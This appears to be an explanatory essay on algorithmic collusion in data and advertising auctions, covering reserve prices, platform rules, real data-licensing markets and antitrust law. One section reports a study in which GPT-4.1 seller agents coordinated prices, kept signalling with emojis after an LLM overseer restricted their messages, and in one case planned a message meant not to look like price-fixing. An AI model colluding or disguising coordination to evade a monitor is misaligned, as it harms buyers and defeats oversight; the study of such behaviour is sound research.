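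The best reserve is 0.5 when buyers compete, however many there are, but it rises with the number of buyers in a ring. Against a ring of $n$ buyers, a reserve of $r$ brings in revenue of $r(1-r^n)$, so the best reserve is 0.70 for five buyers and 0.79 for ten.

All this assumes that the member who values the data most always bids for the ring. Banchio and Skrzypacz, in their review of the older theory, cite McAfee and McMillan's 1992 distinction between strong cartels, whose members can pay one another, and weak ones, whose members can't. A strong cartel can let the member with the highest value win and compensate the rest, while members of a weak one may have to take turns. If two buyers take turns whatever their values, the data sells only when the buyer whose turn it is values it above the reserve $r$. Revenue is then $r(1-r)$, which never exceeds 0.25, so a weak cartel can cost the owner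 more than a strong one.

Second-price auctions make it easy for colluding buyers to take turns winning. The buyer whose turn it is can bid close to its full value at no extra cost, because the losing bid sets the price. A buyer that broke the agreement would have to beat that high bid and pay it. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's model, where both buyers value the item equally, cheating therefore gains almost nothing, and the ring hardly needs the threat of later punishment. Members only need to see who won. A reserve price reduces what the ring earns but does not help break it up.

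### A fixed reserve against learning agents

Banchio and Skrzypacz also tried a reserve price of 0.2 on their Q-learning agents, which valued every item at 1. In first-price auctions, the final bids looked much as they had without a reserve, except that the lowest ones were gone. The agents kept bidding low instead of competing, but stayed above the new minimum.

The reserve may even have helped the agents find the lowest bid that could still win. Against a rival that bids at random, the lowest useful bid wins about 18% of the time with this reserve and 3% without one, so agents are less likely to abandon that bid early. Banchio and Skrzypacz compare the bids below the reserve to the useless negative bids in their earlier test. An owner who sells can therefore count on receiving the reserve, but not much more.

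The outside bidder in their earlier test, which bid at random between 0 and 1, raised revenue more. If both agents bid $b$, the seller earns $(1+b^2)/2$ on average. The agents mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, which gives the seller 0.68 or 0.71. Banchio and Skrzypacz say that the outside bidder significantly reduces the gains from collusion. But at those bids, the agents' combined profit, $b(1-b)$, was still at least 91% of the most they could have earned.

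To add such a competitor, a marketplace would need to attract more real buyers, because items won by a fake bidder would go unsold. At a common bid of 0.60, that would happen 40% of the time and revenue would be 0.36, well below what a fixed reserve of 0.60 would bring in from agents that met it.

### When a refused bid costs the bidder nothing

In one simulation, raising the reserve price reduced revenue. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, modelled two sellers on a site like Amazon. Each used Q-learning to choose a product price and a bid for the sponsored slot at the top of the search results. The highest bid, after some random noise, won the slot, and the winner paid its own bid.

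One of the two sellers gets the slot however little they bid, so together they do best by bidding almost nothing. When many customers looked only at the top slot, the agents learned to bid well below the competitive level. Zhao and Berman then gradually raised the reserve price in a market where 80% of customers looked only at that slot. The reserve made little difference while it was below the agents' usual bids. When it reached those bids, the agents dropped their bids below it, and the platform's profit fell abruptly.

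This result depends on what the platform does with the slot when every bid is below the reserve price. Zhao and Berman assumed that it would show one of the two products there at random, for free. Suppose the slot is worth 1 to each seller and the reserve is 0.30. The table gives each seller's average profit.

| If all bids fall short, the platform | Both bid 0.30 | Both bid less |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the slot away | 0.35 | 0.50 |
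| Leaves the slot empty | 0.35 | 0 |

With the giveaway, the sellers gain by bidding below the reserve. They still have to coordinate, since either could earn 0.70 by bidding 0.30 while the other stayed below the reserve. Once the reserve exceeds 0.50, neither has a reason to outbid the other, because getting a free slot half the time is worth more than paying the reserve for a guaranteed slot.

A data owner that turns down low bids doesn't train the buyers' models for free, so the result should not carry over directly. But an owner could create a milder version of the problem by soon offering the unsold data again at a lower reserve. If the reserve were 0.30 today and 0.10 tomorrow, buyers would learn to wait for the lower price.

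Zhao and Berman found that the platform could recover some of its lost income by raising its commission, a percentage of what the sellers earn from customers. Sellers can't reduce that charge by bidding less for the slot. A data marketplace could do the same only if it can see what buyers earn from the models they train. A commission on the auction payments would shrink along with the bids.

### Reserves learned from past bids

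To set a reserve, a marketplace has to estimate what data is worth. If it relies on past bids, the most obvious evidence, buyers can lower the reserve by bidding low. For example, suppose the marketplace sets each day's reserve at 80% of the previous day's average price. If buyers always bid exactly the reserve, it falls by a fifth every day, and a reserve of 0.50 drops below 0.06 in ten days.

Buyers can keep the reserve price low without planning to. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions, prices averaged 0.24 for items worth 1. A marketplace that set its reserve at 80% of that average would set it at 0.19, which would still allow most of the low bids.

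More careful statistics don't solve the problem if the marketplace assumes that bids reveal values. For the two buyers with values between 0 and 1, the best reserve is 0.5 when they compete. If both bid half their values, the marketplace will conclude that values run from 0 to 0.5 and lower the reserve to 0.25.

A single patient buyer may also profit from bidding below the reserve until the marketplace lowers it. Suppose the buyer values each item at 0.60 and faces a reserve of 0.50, so it earns 0.10 per purchase. If it bids only 0.30 in ten auctions, it gives up a profit of 1. If the marketplace then cuts the reserve to 0.25, the buyer earns 0.35 per purchase, which is 0.25 more than before, so four purchases make up for the loss.

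Bidding low to bring down future reserve prices works best in a small market. Among hundreds of buyers, one buyer's low bids barely affect the estimate used to set the reserve, and its rivals win the items it gives up. If only five companies bid for hospital records, each has far more influence. The marketplace can stop a buyer from lowering its own reserve by calculating that reserve only from other buyers' bids. This doesn't help against a group of colluding buyers, because the members' low bids reduce one another's reserves.

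Setting floors from records that predate the bidding agents avoids the problem. In the advertising simulation by Yang and colleagues, the floor for each item is 80% of the lowest price that would have won it in a set of recorded auctions, which the simulated agents can't change. An item stays unsold if no bid reaches the floor. A live marketplace would have to update its records as values changed, and its floors would then depend on the agents' bids again.

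Yang and colleagues also tested higher floors. Half of the 48 advertisers used a Decision Transformer, which treats bidding as predicting the next step in a sequence. The other half used either a variant of it or BidFlow, their own method. The table shows the average score across all 48 advertisers on data with few purchases. The score counts purchases won, with a deduction when they cost more than the advertiser's target.

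| Floor as a share of the recorded price | Other half uses the variant | Other half uses BidFlow |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36.3 | 26.5 |
| 85% | 20.1 | 24.4 |
| 90% | 20.3 | 20.7 |

Yang and colleagues think that the two related algorithms had settled on low bids together, and that a higher floor ended this. The results of the first increase in the floor fit their explanation, since the score fell by 45% with the variant and 8% with BidFlow. But they base their argument on the second increase, where they misread their own figures. The score rose slightly with the variant and fell by 15% with BidFlow.

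When all 48 advertisers used the variant, the score fell only from 26.6 to 25.8 and then to 25.3 as the floor rose. This is harder to explain if related algorithms tend to settle on low bids together, because identical ones should too, and a higher floor should have hurt them just as much. Yang and colleagues don't report revenue or unsold items at the higher floors, so it is also unclear whether the platform gained from them.

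### Constraints for a platform that controls the bids

A platform that runs the bidding agents as well as the auction can keep prices up without refusing any sales. The payment requirement that Guan and colleagues added at Alibaba works this way. In the earlier example with two buyers and four items, the shared reward did not determine how high the buyers bid. Requiring payments to equal a third of the value won would fix the bids at half of value.

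Every item still sells, but the platform has to choose the fraction, predict each item's value to each buyer, and control all the agents' training. Guan and colleagues took their target from an older bidding method, so sellers would gain little if they were already underpaid under that method. The rule also has no effect on a buyer that brings its own agent.

The equilibrium constraint of Mou and colleagues doesn't need a revenue target. If it makes every agent spend its whole budget, revenue equals the sum of the budgets, so the platform can choose among the possible equilibria based on welfare alone. In one example, three agents with a combined budget of 17.5 compete for ten items. The agents spend their whole budgets in both equilibria, but one equilibrium gives the buyers 5.2% more value.

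At the strictest setting in the larger simulation, revenue was 6.8% higher than with agents that each optimized their own bids, and welfare was 0.6% lower. Even then, only 80% of cases met the equilibrium condition to within 5%. No items went unsold, so buyers' losses came from who won and what they paid.

The platform needs every buyer's budget and values for this, and the exact method works only if all the items are known in advance. Mou and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict suitable bids from the items seen so far, and updated the bids 96 times per episode.

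The constraint works against low bids because these buyers have no use for leftover money. Buyers that want to keep what they don't spend could satisfy an equilibrium condition at very low prices, as in the earlier second-price example where one agent always bid the full value and the other always bid 0.05.

Some platforms might skip separate bids and calculate one price per item from the values and budgets that buyers report. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) studies a method like this for goods that the platform can divide among buyers, such as large numbers of similar ad slots. The platform scales down a buyer's reported values only if the buyer would otherwise exceed its budget, so it uses the full reported values of any buyer with money to spare. The paper proves that the method always earns at least half of the most a seller could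 get from the same buyers, even by charging each a different price. If buyers arrive over time and the platform recalculates prices every day, the guarantee falls to a quarter.

The proof assumes that buyers report honestly. Suppose one buyer values the whole supply at 10 and has a budget of 6, while another values it at 4 and has a budget of 4. The platform charges 6, and the first buyer takes everything. If both reported a tenth of their values, the price would be 1, and the guarantee would hold only for the reported values.

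Caragiannis and colleagues also mention a 2021 result by Balseiro and others that reserve prices can raise both revenue and welfare when buyers maximize value while earning a required return on their spending. A reserve leaves these buyers with less savings to use to overbid for items that others value more, which may explain why welfare can rise even though some items go unsold.

### Platforms that learn their rules

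A platform can also use reinforcement learning to choose its own rules. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to the "buy box", the default offer that a shopping site shows when several sellers stock the same product. The platform learns how to award the box so that the sellers' pricing agents don't settle on high prices together.

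A data marketplace could learn its reserves in a similar way. It would set a reserve, let simulated buyers adapt to it, measure the revenue and then try another. By waiting for buyers to adapt, the marketplace can discover that a lower reserve leads to lower bids. If it adjusted the reserve every day instead, it would treat falling bids as evidence that the data is worth less and lower the reserve to match. The result is only as reliable as the simulated buyers, and a reserve that works against Q-learning agents may fail against language models.

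The marketplace would need enough information to simulate buyers and their agents, but it would not need to see real buyers' values or control their agents. The number of lost sales would depend on the marketplace's goal. If it learned to maximize revenue from the two-buyer ring described earlier, it should end up with a reserve near 0.577 and sell nothing in a third of auctions. If it also counted the value buyers receive, it would choose a lower reserve.

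*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad survey, found very few proposals for preventing collusion between AI systems. Besides the buy-box work, it mentions a study by Abada and Lambin, who reduced collusion by making agents learn separately or by intervening while they learned. Separate learning would rule out the shared rewards used in MAAB and MARL-AFL. But to enforce such a rule, a marketplace would have to inspect how buyers trained their agents, because the bids alone wouldn't reveal whether the agents had learned separately.

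### A supervisor for language-model traders

Language models can talk to one another, so a supervisor can read their messages as well as their bids. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated a metals market in which five buyers and five sellers could each trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. A lot cost each seller \$80 and was worth \$100 to each buyer. When a buyer's bid met a seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. The sellers could message one another, so the danger was that they could agree to keep prices too high.

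In some sessions, another language model read the sellers' messages after every round and scored them for collusion from 1 to 4. The sellers knew about this and had been told they could lose their trading licences for colluding. If that model gave a 4, all sellers received a further warning and could send no more than five characters per message from then on. In other sessions, the seller's chief executive threatened in a message to decommission the agent if its profit margins weren't healthy.

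The table shows the results for sellers based on GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025. The last column is an estimate, obtained by dividing the sellers' total profit by their average profit per lot. The maximum was 150 trades.

| Sellers' situation | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Estimated trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could send messages | \$90.52 | \$451 | 43 |
| Could not send messages | \$87.71 | \$613 | 79 |
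| Messages, with overseer | \$86.24 | \$365 | 58 |
| Messages, with pressure for profit | \$96.26 | \$378 | 23 |
| Messages, with both | \$96.16 | \$450 | 28 |

Agrawal and colleagues treat \$90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between cost and value. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price from \$80 to \$100 would let everyone trade, so we can't tell from a price of \$86 or \$91 alone whether sellers competed. The differences between conditions are better evidence of whether they did.

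The overseer lowered prices by about \$4 and probably increased the number of trades. Sellers that could not send messages charged prices similar to those of sellers under the overseer, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, so the overseer may have worked mainly by cutting off communication. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate after the overseer restricted communication, using emojis or single characters such as a downward arrow. One seller planned a message that would invite others to share information without looking like an attempt to fix prices.

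When the sellers were pressured for profit with a threat of decommissioning, the overseer had practically no effect on the average price. The marketplace could warn the agents and restrict their messages, but the owner's instructions mattered more. Data buyers could give their bidding agents similar instructions about costs, and a marketplace would normally not see them.

A supervisor of this kind needs access to every message, and Q-learning agents don't send any. Language models can also coordinate without messages, as Yao and colleagues' Gemini agents did through their bids alone. The supervisor would then have to judge the bids, and without knowing the buyers' values and budgets, it could easily mistake buyers that are short of money for colluders.

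## Low prices in actual data markets

In late 2026, AI companies that pay for data mostly negotiate licences, pay posted prices or share some of their revenue. None of these arrangements involves learning agents bidding against each other. A company could use such agents without announcing it, but the low bids described so far come from simulations and advertising, not from any known market for training data.

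### What AI companies pay, and who sets the price

News publishers provide some of the best public figures. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes a guide from Prebid, which develops widely used software for ad auctions, to four ways for AI companies to pay publishers. In a direct deal, the AI company and the publisher negotiate a contract. OpenAI's reported agreement with News Corp is worth more than \$250 million over five years. Under pay per access, the AI company pays for each page its crawler fetches. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, is testing a system in which publishers set this price, starting at \$0.001. Under pay per use, the AI company pays for a permitted use of a page, such as a summary. In a revenue share, the AI company pays publishers part of what it earns, based on its own measure of how much each one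 contributed.

A publisher that sets its own price may still earn little. At \$0.001 a page, it would need 50 billion paid fetches a year to match News Corp's income from OpenAI. A crawler that keeps a copy of a page pays only once, no matter how many answers later use it.

Recent deals use several of these models. Condé Nast has signed a multi-year licence with Meta (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Yahoo became the first licensee of a publishers' collective that licenses content for AI search (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Google has been expanding a scheme that pays publishers by value (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*).

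AI companies increasingly pay to use current content in their answers, so much of this money isn't for training. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, estimates that training is now the emphasis in 40% to 50% of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). In 2024, the vast majority of announced deals included training.

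Marketplaces for other kinds of data work more like shops. On platforms such as AWS Data Exchange, sellers post prices that seldom change and the platform charges a transaction fee (Hossain and Chen, 2023, *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality*). Hossain and Chen noted that the auction designs researchers had proposed were not yet in use in real data markets. One reason is that buyers often can't tell what a dataset is worth until they have trained a model on it.

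### Low prices without collusion

Prices can stay low for several reasons even if buyers never coordinate, including the chance that buyers won't have to pay at all. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, blames unresolved copyright lawsuits for the slow growth of the market for training data. The US Department of Justice has argued in the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft that training on publishers' content is fair use, which would make a licence unnecessary.

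Suppose an AI company could copy an archive without permission and expects a 30% chance that a court will later make it pay \$10 million. If it considers only the expected cost, it will pay at most \$3 million for a licence, even if the archive is worth far more to it. Other companies that make the same calculation will offer similar amounts without communicating.

Buyers also have little reason to pay much for content they can easily replace. And a single powerful buyer can hold prices down without help from its rivals. Singh argues that Google has this kind of power in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* (2026). Google uses the same crawlers for search and AI training, so publishers can't keep their content out of training without disappearing from its search results. They can block other AI companies' crawlers without losing search traffic from Google.

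No public lawsuit appears to accuse AI companies of agreeing on what to pay for data. Publishers and the education company Chegg brought three antitrust cases over Google's conduct alone, and a federal judge dismissed all three in 2026. The judge found, among other things, that the complaints in two of the cases had not plausibly shown that Google agreed to provide search traffic in exchange for content. Singh points out that the rulings reject particular legal theories and leave room for a case based on Google's power as a buyer.

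A lawsuit from September 2026 alleges an agreement among AI companies, but it concerns the pace of AI development. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI coordinated a slowdown that made subscriptions less valuable.

Publishers are joining a coalition called SPUR to curb AI companies' unpaid use of their content. It has more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026), and is developing standards for tracking how AI companies use content and for supporting licensing deals.

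### Selling the same data to several buyers

An advertising slot usually goes to one advertiser, but a data owner can sell copies of the same data to many buyers at almost no extra cost. This weakens the case for an auction with one winner. If three buyers value a dataset at 10, 4 and 2, a second-price auction for one copy brings in 4. A posted price of 4 sells two copies for a total of 8, and a posted price of 10 sells one copy for 10.

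Low bids can't directly reduce a posted price, but an owner that bases its price on past sales is as exposed as a marketplace that learns its reserve price from past bids.

Copying also creates a problem for buyers. If two drug companies compete to develop the same treatment, the records that one buys can reduce the value of the other's research. Hossain and Chen include this harm in a model where buyers choose among datasets at posted prices. Buyer $i$'s utility is

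$$U_i = g_i(\gamma_i) - \sum_{j\ne i} e_{ij}(\gamma_j) - \mathcal{T}_i .$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the set of datasets that buyer $i$ purchases, and $g_i$ is what the buyer gains from them after paying the sellers. The harm to buyer $i$ from buyer $j$'s purchases is $e_{ij}$, and $\mathcal{T}_i$ is a charge by the platform. Without the charge, each buyer picks the datasets that give it the largest gain and ignores the harm to the other buyers.

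This can eliminate the whole benefit of the market. Suppose each of three buyers gains 1 from its favorite dataset and 0.9 from an alternative. Buying the favorite harms each of the other two buyers by 0.5, while buying the alternative harms nobody. All three buy their favorites, so each suffers a harm of 1 from the other two purchases and has a net gain of zero. If they had all bought the alternatives, each would have gained 0.9.

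Hossain and Chen propose charging each buyer a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference between the harm it causes and the harm it suffers. Buyers that suffer more harm than they cause receive money, and the charges add up to zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the favorite in the example is effectively worth only 0.5, so every buyer chooses the alternative and there is no harm to charge for.

They prove that the best equilibrium falls short of maximum welfare by at most $n(1-\alpha)$ for $n$ buyers, plus an allowance for errors in predicting the harm. With ten buyers and $\alpha = 0.9$, the shortfall is at most 1 plus that allowance. But the platform has to estimate how much every purchase hurts every other buyer. Buyers that don't know their own gains also have a lot to learn, since ten datasets can be combined in 1,024 ways.

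A shared reward that included this harm would also steer the three buyers to the alternatives, because each favorite harms the other buyers more than it helps the one who buys it. This supports training buyers' agents together. However, the model's measure of welfare counts only the buyers. It leaves out the sellers of the favorites, who lose their sales, and the buyers' customers, who may benefit because some of the harm may be ordinary competition.

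### How low prices shrink the supply

Data owners can also withdraw, produce less data or spend less on checking it. Suppose six hospitals can each prepare one set of records a year, at costs of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The first set is worth 16 to the buyers as a group, and each further set is worth 2 less than the one before. At a price of 6 per set, all six hospitals can cover their costs. The buyers pay 36 for records worth 66, a gain of 30.

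Now the buyers' agents learn to bid 2. In the first year, the hospitals have already prepared their records, so all six sell. The buyers pay 12 and gain 54. From the second year on, only the two cheapest hospitals take part, and the buyers' gain drops to 26. The buyers gain 24 more than before in the first year but 4 less than before in every later year, so six more years cancel the first year's extra gain.

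The table shows the yearly results once the hospitals have adjusted to each price.

| Price | Hospitals selling | Value of the records | Buyers' gain | Hospitals' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 66 | 30 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 52 | 36 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 42 | 33 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 30 | 26 | 1 |

A cartel that knew the hospitals' costs would stop lowering its bids at 4, where the buyers gain most. Learning agents could easily bid lower. In simulations like MARL-AFL's, data owners never leave the market, so agents trained there can't learn that low bids reduce the supply.

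Supply can also disappear suddenly. Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani (2025), in *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market*, model sellers that choose how much data to produce. A buyer pays a price $p$ multiplied by the accuracy it gets, and accuracy rises more and more slowly as data is added. In a simple version with one seller and one buyer, let accuracy be $1-1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ units of data (at least one), and let each unit cost 1 to produce. The seller's profit is

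$$p\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right) - n ,$$

which is highest at $n = (p/2)^{2/3}$. At a price of 16, the seller produces 4 units, and at 8 it produces about 2.5. Below 6.75, no amount of data covers its cost, so the seller produces nothing. Chaintreau and colleagues were studying rules that require balanced data rather than low bids, but they found a similar danger. In a small market, such a rule can drive out the producers altogether.

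### Agencies that bid for competing advertisers

The closest evidence from real auctions comes from marketing agencies that bid for several advertisers. Like the agency in Chen and colleagues' model, they can hold back the losing clients' bids so that the winner pays less. *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2019) points out that an agency can also divide search terms among its clients so that they don't bid against each other.

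Decarolis and Rovigatti used data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions from 2014 to 2017 to study what happened as advertisers came to rely on fewer agencies. A simple comparison could be misleading, because a search term that becomes more popular may attract both higher bids and different agencies. They therefore looked at changes caused by 21 acquisitions and two divestments among the large agency networks. Each deal affected many small markets at once, and no single market was large enough to have prompted it.

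Markets affected by a merger saw their concentration index rise by 245 points on average. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent, so a merger of two agencies with 11% each would raise it by about as much. Decarolis and Rovigatti estimate that such a rise reduced Google's revenue by 11.3%. Higher concentration was associated with lower prices per click, but not with fewer keywords or searches.

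This is a short-run estimate. Google has since changed its reserve prices and reduced the number of slots, which Decarolis and Rovigatti think may be a response to stronger agencies. Platforms can also offer bidding software directly to advertisers, as Alibaba does. Decarolis warns in an American Economic Association summary of the research that this could help platforms keep their monopoly power.

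Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues (2023), in *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions*, studied individual bids from a major search engine for 71 popular keywords in 2010 and 2011. For each keyword, one agency represented exactly two bidders. The researchers compared repeated auctions for each keyword with models of competitive and coordinated bidding, and found coordination in 55% of the keywords. They then estimated how much the advertisers valued clicks and how much the advertisers would have paid if they had competed. The search engine's losses came to between 5.3% and 10.4% of competitive revenue at most.

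About three quarters of that loss was indirect, because independent advertisers also lowered their bids. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) explains how this happens in a generalised second-price auction. In its example, five advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four slots bring 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. When everyone competes, the search engine earns 96.

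If one agency represents the first, second and fourth advertisers, it can lower the fourth advertiser's bid from 1.60 to just above 1. The third advertiser, which is independent, then pays less for its slot. It has less reason to want the slot above, so under the paper's bidding rule its bid falls from 2.30 to 2. The agency can then cut the second advertiser's bid from 3.15 to just above 2.

| Slot | Advertiser | Price per click if all compete | Price per click with the agency |
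|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agency client | 3.15 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Agency client | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| 3 | Independent | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Agency client | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The seller's revenue falls from 96 to about 67, although every advertiser keeps its slot. The independent advertiser also pays less, so competitors outside the agency don't necessarily protect the seller's revenue.

These studies show that buyers with a common bidding agent can lower prices in a real market. The percentages would not apply to a data auction with a single winner, because the indirect effect depends on lower slots, which that auction does not have. The agencies also coordinated bids for clients they already represented, whereas separate learning agents would have to reach low bids on their own.

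### Competition law and shared software

US and EU law prohibit buyers' cartels, but tacit collusion is generally legal. Shared software is harder to classify because competitors may let the same program make their decisions without ever communicating with each other.

The economists Decarolis and Rovigatti argued in 2021 that the agencies in their study were acting legally. An agency is a separate company that decides on its own how to bid for its clients. They saw two possible exceptions. Advertisers might break the law if they agreed to hire the same agency to coordinate their prices. EU limits on joint purchasing might also apply if an agency controlled so much of the market that its bidding led Google to offer a worse service.

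Even an explicit agreement about bidding can be hard to challenge. The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the contact lens seller 1-800 Contacts over agreements with at least 14 competitors that limited bidding on each other's brand names. The commission ruled against the company, but a federal appeals court overturned that decision in June 2021. The agreements had settled trademark disputes, and the court found that the commission had not proved they harmed competition overall.

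Most of the recent cases about shared pricing software concern sellers. Private plaintiffs filed dozens of these cases in 2025 against companies in housing, hotels, health care and other industries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Algorithmic Price-Setting Gets Antitrust Scrutiny Across Sectors* (2025). In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, decided in August 2025, a federal appeals court sided with Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The court held that the licences did not restrain competition between the hotels, which remained free to ignore the software's recommendations.

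California has since passed a law aimed at such software, and the law took effect in January 2026. It prohibits companies from using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The definition covers any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. A program that trained rival buyers' agents on each other's bids might meet that definition, but a plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement.

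### Is a shared reward an agreement?

No court appears to have decided whether training rival buyers' agents on a shared reward counts as coordination. It arguably does, because the reward gives each agent credit for its competitors' winnings. The trainer also needs information that competitors would normally keep from each other, such as their budgets and what the data is worth to them. If several drug companies knowingly hired one firm to train their agents this way, the arrangement would look much like advertisers choosing a common agency to coordinate their prices. It might not matter that each agent later bids separately, since it would have learned during training to bid low.

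However, the buyers may not have agreed to anything. At Alibaba, the platform designed the reward and collects the auction payments, so it loses money when bids fall. An advertiser that signs up for automated bidding may not know how the platform trained the agent that bids for it. The reward also has a legitimate purpose, to direct each item to the buyer that values it most, and MAAB includes bar agents to keep bids up.

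Much would therefore depend on who chose the reward, what the buyers knew and whether they could reject the agent's bids. A buyer that could overrule its agent would be in a similar position to the Las Vegas hotels, but agents usually bid without the buyer's approval. The evidence might be easier to find than in most cases of suspected tacit collusion, because the training code would show whether each agent's reward included its rivals' winnings.
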